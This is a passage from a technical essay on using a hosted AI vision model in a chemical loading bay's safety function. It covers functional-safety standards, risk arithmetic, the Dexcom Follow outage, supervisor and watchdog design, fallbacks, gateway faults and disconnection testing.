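An operator would find little to certify the model against. In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the part on software advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation at SIL 1. This advice covers only fault correction, so it does not rule out other uses of AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes risk factors and possible methods for three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements.

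In the bay with cameras alone, the AI is part of the safety function. If the model instead managed the loading pump, with the gas detector as a safeguard, conventional equipment would be protecting people from the model's mistakes. That arrangement is much easier to justify under existing standards, because the safety case depends on the detector and the operator doesn't have to prove anything about the model's accuracy.

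A successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn the report into requirements. The German standards body DIN says on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, that engineers should use the first part together with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the series covers machine learning in detail and considers how security threats can affect safety. A third part will give examples of application, but it was still an ISO/IEC committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

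Even a finished standard might not help the bay much, because someone would have to supply evidence about how the model was built and changed, and the provider has not promised the operator that evidence. The maker of a small local classifier could supply it far more easily.

### The dispute over safety credit

A site like the bay has three defensible policies: keep hosted models out of safety functions, use them but give them no safety credit, or give them limited credit under certain conditions. The joint guidance comes closest to excluding them. Anthropic's usage policy is more permissive because it allows Claude to control hazardous equipment under certain conditions.

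Excluding a component from a safety function is simple to enforce. An inspector can quickly see whether a cable connects the cameras' controller to the valve, and a later manager cannot quietly replace the gas detector with a system that was never allowed to control the valve.

Refusing a useful detector can also lead to injuries and deaths. A bay with no protection would have about five unstopped releases over a working life of 25 years. With cameras that failed one time in ten, it would have an average of half an unstopped release over the same period. A standard that ruled out the cameras would therefore allow four or five accidents that they could have prevented by closing the valve.

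This argument is much weaker where a conventional device exists. At the bay, the choice is between cameras and a gas detector, and the detector leaves a tenth as many releases unstopped as the cameras do. The argument remains strong where no conventional device would work. No simple sensor can detect that a driver has collapsed beside the tanker, or that an employee's message to a support chatbot hints at suicide. Banning hosted models in such cases would often leave no automatic protection.

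Using the model without taking credit for it avoids most of this burden, because nobody has to prove how well the cameras work. The bay keeps its gas detector, and the cameras close the same valve. The PFD falls from 0.01 to 0.0055, although the safety case still claims only 0.01. Across 1,000 such bays, unstopped releases would fall from 2 a year to 1.1.

That saving depends on staff keeping up their hourly patrols. If the patrols lapse, releases become more frequent, and the benefit disappears when

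releases per year × 0.0055 = 0.002

which happens at about 0.36 releases a year instead of 0.2. So if the patrols had been preventing more than about one release every six years, giving them up would leave the bay worse off than with no cameras. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for hosted models, but the operator can make a rough estimate by recording the faults that patrols find and judging how many would have led to a release.

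Giving a system zero credit in the safety calculation doesn't stop staff from relying on it when they see it working every day. HSE already asks designers to consider failures of ordinary equipment that place more demands on the safety system, and they should consider lost patrols in the same way. CISA and its partners recommend that staff keep their manual skills and learn to check AI output with other instruments and their own senses. At the bay, the operator could make the patrols compulsory and occasionally switch the cameras off for a shift. These measures cost money, and the cameras may have been intended to save money.

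The case for limited credit starts from the same weakness. Once an operator claims a layer, it has to document and test it, whereas an unclaimed alarm may sit for months with an expired key. A claim of 0.1 is also much easier to support than one of 0.01. Suppose the bay had a very bad year, with the outages (0.006), late answers (0.005), harmful silent change (0.016) and 19-day cutoff (0.052) from the earlier examples, and kept loading throughout. Adding 0.005 for the valve gives

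0.006 + 0.005 + 0.016 + 0.052 + 0.005 = 0.084

The total is far above the bay's target of 0.01 but below 0.1. That would leave 0.016 for releases the model misses. By the rule of three, 188 clips without a miss would be enough to show a miss rate within that limit.

But an operator usually claims credit for one safeguard to spend less on another. If the cameras were credited with a tenfold risk reduction, the bay could install a cheaper gas detector with a PFD of 0.1 and still reach a calculated PFD of 0.01, provided the cameras and detector each had their own valve. During a 19-day cutoff, the bay would rely on the detector alone, at ten times the accepted risk. The claim is also invalid if the same event can both cause a release and disconnect the model. In the earlier example, one release in ten began with a power cut, which alone accounted for the entire 0.1 probability of failure allowed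 for the cameras.

For the bay, the best of the three policies is to use the cameras but give them no credit toward the target, because a detector that meets the target alone is available and affordable. Limited credit makes more sense where no conventional device can detect the hazard, but the operator would need evidence from its own tests, advance notice of changes to the model, and assurance that no single cause could both create the hazard and make the model unavailable.

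A safety function that depends on a remotely hosted model would also need a planned response to every fault it can detect. Clause 11.3 of the first edition of IEC 61511-1 requires this for any part on which a rarely needed safety function entirely depends. When such a part fails, the operator must either bring the process to a safe state or repair the part within a set time, using other measures in the meantime that reduce the risk at least as much as the working function did. A supervisor who keeps the process running without those measures, hoping the provider will soon restore service, meets neither requirement.

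## What the system does when the model is late, missing or changed

Late on Friday 29 November 2019, the Dexcom Follow app stopped passing on alerts. Dexcom makes a sensor that measures the blood glucose of people with diabetes, and Follow sends the readings to the phones of parents and other carers. Many rely on it to wake them if a child's glucose falls dangerously low at night. *Parents of Children With Diabetes Are Furious Following the Blackout* (Mukherjee, 2019) quotes a parent who woke at 6 a.m. to find that the app had been down since 1 a.m. without sending a "no data" notification. Dexcom posted one of its first public notices on Facebook at 8:03 a.m. Pacific time. *Dexcom CEO apologizes for remote monitoring outage* (Crotti, 2019) reports that a ten-year-old's glucose dropped sharply that night, and the parents found out only because the child's moans woke a brother.

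The wearers' own monitors kept working, but Follow did not recover fully until the middle of the next week, MedTech Dive reports. Although no AI model was involved, the loading bay as first designed has the same flaw. Its controller leaves the valve open when no answer comes, just as the parents took a quiet phone to mean that the child was fine. A timer on the parent's phone could have detected the failure without Dexcom's servers. If it had sounded after 20 minutes without a new reading, the parent who slept until 6 a.m. would have woken at about 1:20.

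A fallback also has to work before anyone knows the cause of the failure. Muoio's *Weekend server overload brings down Dexcom's CGM alert feature* reports that Dexcom first blamed overloaded servers and said none of its own updates was responsible. Two weeks later, its chief executive blamed badly configured components that the company had added while moving to a new cloud platform. Dexcom's *Cloudflare, GCP IAM outage* (2025) shows that Follow went down again for over two hours on 12 June 2025. The cause this time was the Google Cloud failure that also hit Cloudflare.

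### A supervisor for the loading bay

The bay needs a supervisor, a small program on the local controller that determines whether to accept each answer from the model. This resembles the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as a capable but untrusted controller, a simple safe one, and a monitor that switches between them. At the bay, the hosted model is the untrusted controller, and the safe controller closes the valve.

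The supervisor closes the valve after two frames in a row without a valid "clear". In the worst case, the first two frames come 5 and 10 seconds after a release begins. If each goes 12 seconds without an answer, the valve starts to close 22 seconds after the release begins, just in time.

```
FRAME_INTERVAL = 5 s
DEADLINE       = 12 s     (from when the camera takes the frame)
LIMIT          = 2        (frames in a row without a valid "clear")
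TEST_INTERVAL  = 10 min

every FRAME_INTERVAL:
    take a frame and print a new random code in one corner
    send it, without waiting for earlier answers

for each frame, in order, once its answer arrives or DEADLINE passes:
    valid = the answer arrived in time
            and is complete
            and repeats the code on this frame
            and names the model that passed the tests
            and gives exactly "clear" or "release"
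    if valid and the verdict is "clear":
        count = 0
    else:
        count = count + 1
    if count = LIMIT:
        go to FALLBACK

every TEST_INTERVAL:
    send stored frames that show a release, one at a time,
        until two have each received a valid "release"
    if 10 in a row do not receive one:
        go to FALLBACK

FALLBACK:
    stop the pump, close the valve, sound the alarm
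    keep sending frames, but hold the valve closed until
        60 answers in a row are valid
        and the model passes 30 test clips
        and a person checks the bay and presses reset
```

The valve also closes if one frame gets a positive answer and the next gets none, because neither frame has produced a valid "clear". The stored test frames have their own check and never reset the count.

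The OPC Foundation, which publishes communication standards for industrial equipment, applies the same principle to safety messages in *7.2.2 Behaviour*. The receiving device starts a timer just before each request and takes a safe action unless a reply arrives in time and passes checks on its integrity, origin and timeliness. Getting a message through can take up to two timeouts. At the bay, two consecutive 12-second waits would take 24 seconds, which is too long, so the controller sends each frame without waiting for the previous answer.

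The random code guards against old or misdirected answers, much like the number that changes with every request in the OPC standard. With three digits, a stray answer would match by chance about one time in a thousand. The operator would have to check during validation how often the model misreads the code, since each misreading would cause a needless failure.

Ordinary software libraries do not make these checks reliably. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (Klymenko, 2026) tested two popular libraries against a simulated provider in 15 scripted scenarios. When the provider never answered, the libraries' default settings kept the caller waiting for 243 and 181 seconds. Both libraries also passed on a truncated answer as if it were complete. At the bay, "No release at the hose, but vapour near the rear axle" could be shortened to "No release at the hose". Klymenko's replacement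 layer stopped waiting for the unresponsive provider after about 10 seconds and rejected none of 700 calls to a working server.

The supervisor can crash too. A watchdog timer is a separate circuit that acts unless it receives a regular pulse. At the bay, it would close the valve if the controller sent no pulse for 2 seconds. The pulse has to come from the part of the program that checks the answers, because one part of a program can freeze while another keeps running.

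### Frames with a known answer

A model that promptly answers "clear" to everything would pass every check except the test with stored frames. On average, a fault like this starts halfway between two tests, so with a test every 10 minutes it stays hidden for about 5 minutes. If it happens once a year, it adds about 0.00001 to the PFD. With a daily test it would add 0.0014, and with a monthly one 0.04, which is four times the bay's whole allowance.

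If an answer is late or wrong, the controller sends another frame, and the test fails only after ten such answers in a row. With 0.5% of answers late, the tests alone would halt loading about 500 times a year if a single late answer were enough to fail one. Because failing takes ten in a row, late answers to the tests add less than one stop a year, even if half of them are followed by another late one.

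The tests add about 288 calls a day to the bay's 17,280. The controller should pick the test frames at random from a large set and alter each slightly, in case a server between it and the model has stored the answer to an identical picture. This test can reveal a total failure but not a partial loss of accuracy, which change detectors and longer clip tests are meant to detect.

Stored frames also bypass the camera, so they would not reveal that it had frozen on a picture of an empty bay. The model would keep reporting "clear", which would be correct for that picture. To detect this fault, the controller could switch a small lamp in one corner of the camera's view on and off and check that the brightness there changes. A weekly puff of harmless vapour would test the lens, the lighting and the model together.

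### Returning to the model

*JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a real supervisor of this type on a solar telescope in China. It switches away from a remote language model after three failed checks in a row, each with a 5-second timeout, and switches back after one successful call. This rule suits a telescope, where other equipment checks every command for safety and a poor decision means some lost observations.

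At the bay, returning so readily would be a mistake. If a quarter of calls fail at random, as at the peak of OpenAI's outage in June 2025, two failures in a row occur on average once in

(1 + 0.25)/0.25² = 20 calls

or every 100 seconds. With a return after one good answer, the valve would open and close about 200 times in six hours. The bay's rule of 60 valid answers in a row would keep it closed. In normal service, with 0.5% of answers late, the model would pass that part of the test about three times out of four.

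The OPC standard is stricter about messages that arrive damaged or with the wrong identity. According to OPC Foundation's *9.4 PFH and PFD values of a logical safety communication link*, a second such error within 6 minutes on links rated up to SIL 2 forces a safe state that only a person can end. If the bay treated late answers this way, it would stop about 26 times a day. The rule works for industrial safety links because their errors are very rare.

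### False stops and why staff disable them

Even the bay's more lenient rule will often stop loading when there is no release. The table assumes the bay loads round the clock, makes 6.3 million calls a year and gets 0.5% of its answers late. Delays tend to cluster, so the last column assumes that half of all late answers are followed by another late one.

| Late answers in a row before closing | Valve starts to close by | Stops a year, independent delays | Stops a year, clustered delays |
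|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | second 17 | 31,000 | 16,000 |
| 2 | second 22 | 158 | 7,900 |
| 3 | second 27 | 0.8 | 3,900 |
| 12 | second 72 | almost none | 8 |

The operator can't solve this by waiting longer, because after three late answers the valve already starts to close 5 seconds too late. Outages cause additional stops. Downtime of 0.6% amounts to 53 hours a year, which means 19 stops if each outage lasts 2.8 hours, or 315 if each lasts 10 minutes.

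Even 158 false stops a year would mean 790 for every real release. Drivers would wait, supervisors would complain, and everyone would come to assume that a closed valve meant a slow server. Somebody would eventually fit a bypass. In this design the same counter responds to real releases, so a bypass would leave the bay with no protection. Four days a year without protection would use up the bay's entire allowed PFD. It would be safer to give staff a key that overrides only the stops caused by missing answers, with a short time limit and a record of each use.

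Reducing the number of late answers is a better remedy. The controller can send a copy of a frame to another server if no answer has come after a few seconds. It could also take a frame every second. Ten frames in a row could then miss their deadlines before second 22, so one or two slow answers would no longer matter. The controller would still close the valve on two positives in a row. Taking a frame every second would require five times as many calls, and a slow spell of more than about 10 seconds would still stop loading.

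### Choosing a fallback

The simplest fallback at the bay is to stop loading. This removes nearly all of the 0.006 that missing answers added to the PFD, but those missing answers then halt loading for 53 hours a year. At $2,000 an hour, that costs about $105,000 a year, several times the price of a wired gas detector.

The table compares the alternatives, assuming that a person watching the bay and a local model each miss one release in five. The cutoff column covers 19 days, the length of the Claude Fable 5 cutoff.

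| Fallback | Added to PFD by ordinary outages | Added by a 19-day cutoff | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Almost none | Almost none | Lost loading |
| Person watching | 0.0012 | 0.010 | Someone free to come at any hour |
| Wired gas detector | 0.00006 | 0.0005 | Purchase and regular testing |
| Local model | 0.0012 | 0.010 | A computer on site and a separate validation |
| Second provider | 0.0004 | 0.0002, or 0.052 if the same order covers both | A second account and a separate validation |

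A person or a local model can cover short outages, but over a long cutoff either would use up the bay's whole allowance. IEC 61511 requires a temporary measure to reduce the risk as much as the working function did, and neither does. The detector does, but a bay that has one should keep it on all the time, not just during outages. The second provider needs its own tests even if it serves a model with the same name, because *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* found that speed, error codes and reply formats differ between hosts.

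Every alternative to stopping also takes time to start. By the time the supervisor has counted two missing answers, there is only enough time left to close the valve if a release began with the outage. The bay should therefore close first and reopen once the replacement is ready. A bay with a second provider can avoid the stop by acting sooner. If the first provider has not answered within 6 seconds, the controller sends the same frame to the second, which has the remaining 6 seconds to answer.

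The person needs a clear view, a stop button and a position outside the reach of a cloud. People's attention to rare events fades within about half an hour, so two people should take turns. The arrangement also needs a time limit, perhaps two hours, or it will become the normal way of working.

### How well local models do the task

The closest evidence is *Edge-Aware and Content-Adaptive Infrared Gas Leak Detection for Industrial Safety Monitoring* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which describes a small model, with 14 million weights, trained to find gas plumes in infrared images. The model missed 20.6% of the leaks in its test, compared with 29.4% for the standard model it was based on. It took about 15 milliseconds per image on a workstation graphics card, so speed would not be a problem at the bay. Li and colleagues have not yet tested it on the low-power computers that plants usually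 install.

These results are for individual images rather than whole leaks. At the bay, a fast model could process four frames before second 22. It would fail to get two positives in a row on about 11% of releases if its misses were independent, and on about 21% if it missed the same faint plume every time. The higher figure is safer for planning because very small, distant or indistinct plumes did cause misses in the test. About 14% of the model's detections were false, but that rate can't be applied to the bay, where almost no frames show a leak.

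A larger general model is not necessarily better. *Multimodal Benchmark for Safety Assessment in Industrial Inspection Scenarios* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested general vision models on 1,250 frames from robots that inspect tunnels, power facilities and petrochemical plants. Some smaller models beat larger ones. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that is now old, classed more than 30% of normal scenes as hazardous. At the bay's frame rate, that would be over 5,000 false alarms a day. The test covered many hazards, including missing helmets, so a model asked only about gas might do better. But most of the false alarms in the test came from glare, reflections and shadows, which are also common in a loading bay.

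*Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (2026) found that small general models are less accurate in cluttered scenes, and *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) found that they tend to overestimate risks in the home. Overestimating is the better error for a fallback that runs only 0.6% of the time, since a needless stop does less harm than a missed release. A specialised detector still looks like the better choice for the bay.

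The operator has to install and test the chosen fallback model before an outage. The solar telescope's design includes a local language model as the next fallback, but Tong and colleagues had not yet measured its performance because the station was waiting for the hardware. In the meantime, the telescope's working fallback was the older rule-based scheduler. The team intends eventually to run everything locally, without a remote model.

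### When stopping is dangerous

Closing a valve quickly can cause a leak, because stopping the moving liquid suddenly makes the pressure surge. If one emergency closure in 1,000 opened a joint, 158 false stops a year would add 0.158 releases a year to the bay's usual 0.2. The closing valve would limit the escape only if the joint were downstream of it. A controlled stop that slows the pump first would reduce the surge, but it has to finish within the same 30 seconds.

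In a road tunnel, a model might adjust the fans that clear exhaust fumes. Switching the fans off when the model stops responding could poison people, so the fallback should normally be a fixed high speed. During a fire, that speed could push smoke towards people trapped in the tunnel. The local controller therefore needs a separate fire plan, triggered by ordinary heat or smoke detectors. The OPC standard sets the default safe value to zero but lets a designer choose another for cases like this.

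In patient care, a machine often cannot reach a safe state on its own. A child's glucose keeps changing whether or not anyone receives the readings. The fallback is a loud alarm on the carer's own device and another way to measure glucose. In *My system seems to be experiencing an outage. What do I do?*, Dexcom tells users to make treatment decisions with a blood glucose meter until the system works again. According to MedTech Dive, some families already ran an independent open-source service alongside Dexcom's Follow so that each could back up the other.

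An emergency call centre has to keep taking calls even when the model that screens them doesn't respond. Those calls should go straight to the queue for a human call-taker. This protects callers only if the centre has enough staff, so it has to plan its shifts for the possibility that the model will be unavailable at the busiest hour.

### Faults in the switching software

Gateways, the software that switches between models, can fail in new ways. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) classifies these faults by the layer where they start: the network, the streaming of answers, the stored conversation, the model's behaviour, or the control of costs and limits. It also separates loud faults, which raise errors, from silent ones, which return a success code with the wrong content.

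Their catalogue has only five entries. One of the loud faults involves a counter that tracks how many requests are in progress. When a provider fails, some requests end without being subtracted from the count, and the gateway eventually rejects everything because it appears to be full. If a gateway allowed 20 requests at once and every failed call stayed on the counter, the bay's 12 calls a minute would fill it in under two minutes. After a two-minute outage, the gateway would therefore keep rejecting calls until somebody reset it. In another loud fault, a routine health check made a slow database query that froze all other requests. The third is the burst of simultaneous retries that Pandey and Singh had seen in their earlier tests.

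Silent faults are worse for a safety function. In Pandey and Singh's test system, the switching program kept the histories of all conversations in one shared store. With 5 conversations at once, it worked almost perfectly. With 100, the backup provider received pieces of other people's conversations, and only about 28% of conversations kept their context, yet every request returned a success code. An integrator with 50 bays could mix up frames in the same way, and a "clear" for one bay could hold open the valve at another. The random code on each frame would catch this.

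In the remaining entry, a model issued several commands at once and a gateway gave them all the same number, so the receiving program joined them into one unusable string. If the bay's model were an agent that had to close the valve and sound the alarm, the same fault could prevent both. The bay avoids this by accepting only a verdict from the model and leaving the actions to the controller.

Five cases can't show how common such faults are, and three come from one open-source gateway, LiteLLM. Pandey and Singh found no report of a change in a model's own behaviour that met their standard of evidence, probably because such changes are hard to document. Even so, all five faults arose in software that operators install partly to improve reliability. A few dozen lines of code on the local controller are easier to check than a general-purpose gateway.

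### Staff who have lost practice

A fallback that depends on people works only if they can still do the job. Evidence from medicine suggests that skill can fade within months. In examinations done without AI, doctors at four colonoscopy centres in Poland found precancerous growths about 28% of the time before the centres introduced an AI aid, and about 22% of the time afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

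The Dexcom outage suggests the same thing. A parent whose child was diagnosed before Follow existed told MedTech Dive that losing it must have been a much greater shock for carers who had never managed without it. After a few years, new staff at the bay would be in the same position, because they would have learnt to load tankers with the cameras in place and might never have looked for a leak themselves.

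Nobody seems to have measured how fast this happens to plant staff who work alongside a hosted model. The operator can measure it on site by turning the cameras off, staging a release and timing how long each shift takes to notice. If the times grow from one drill to the next, the drills are too far apart.

### The disconnection test

A disconnection test deliberately cuts off the model and checks how the system responds. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what a safety case must establish about any switch to a fallback: that the monitor detects the hazard early enough, that the fallback can keep the system safe, and that nobody has overlooked parts that both depend on. Unplugging a cable tests only some of this, so the testers also need a simulated provider, like Klymenko's, that produces bad answers on command.

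The tests should start with an empty pipe, or with water instead of the chemical. In the timed tests, the simulated release begins just after a cleared frame.

| What the testers do | What counts as passing |
|---|---|
| Unplug the network | The valve starts to close by second 22 and is shut by second 30 |
| Accept frames but never answer | The same times |
| Send cut-off answers, refusals, or errors with a success code | The controller counts each as a missing answer |
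| Answer with another frame's code or another model's name | The controller counts each as a missing answer |
| Answer "clear" to every frame | The stored frames expose the fault, and the valve starts to close within 12 minutes |
| Freeze the controller's program | The watchdog starts to close the valve within 2 seconds |
| Cut the mains power to the bay | The valve closes by its own spring |
| Make a quarter of calls fail for an hour | The valve closes and stays closed |
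| Restore the service | Loading resumes only after the clips, the valid answers and a person's reset |
| Keep the model off for a whole shift | Staff follow the written plan without improvising or fitting a bypass |

One successful test proves little. By the rule of three, 30 disconnections without a failure show with 95% confidence that the fallback fails less than one time in ten. That is enough for ordinary outages, because the bay needs the fallback only 0.6% of the time:

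0.006 × 0.1 = 0.0006

The controller can run most of the 30 automatically at night, while no tanker is connected. The whole-shift test needs people and takes up some loading time, so the operator might run it four times a year and after any change to the controller, the network or the provider. At least one should be unannounced and on a night shift, with the usual engineer off duty and unreachable by phone.
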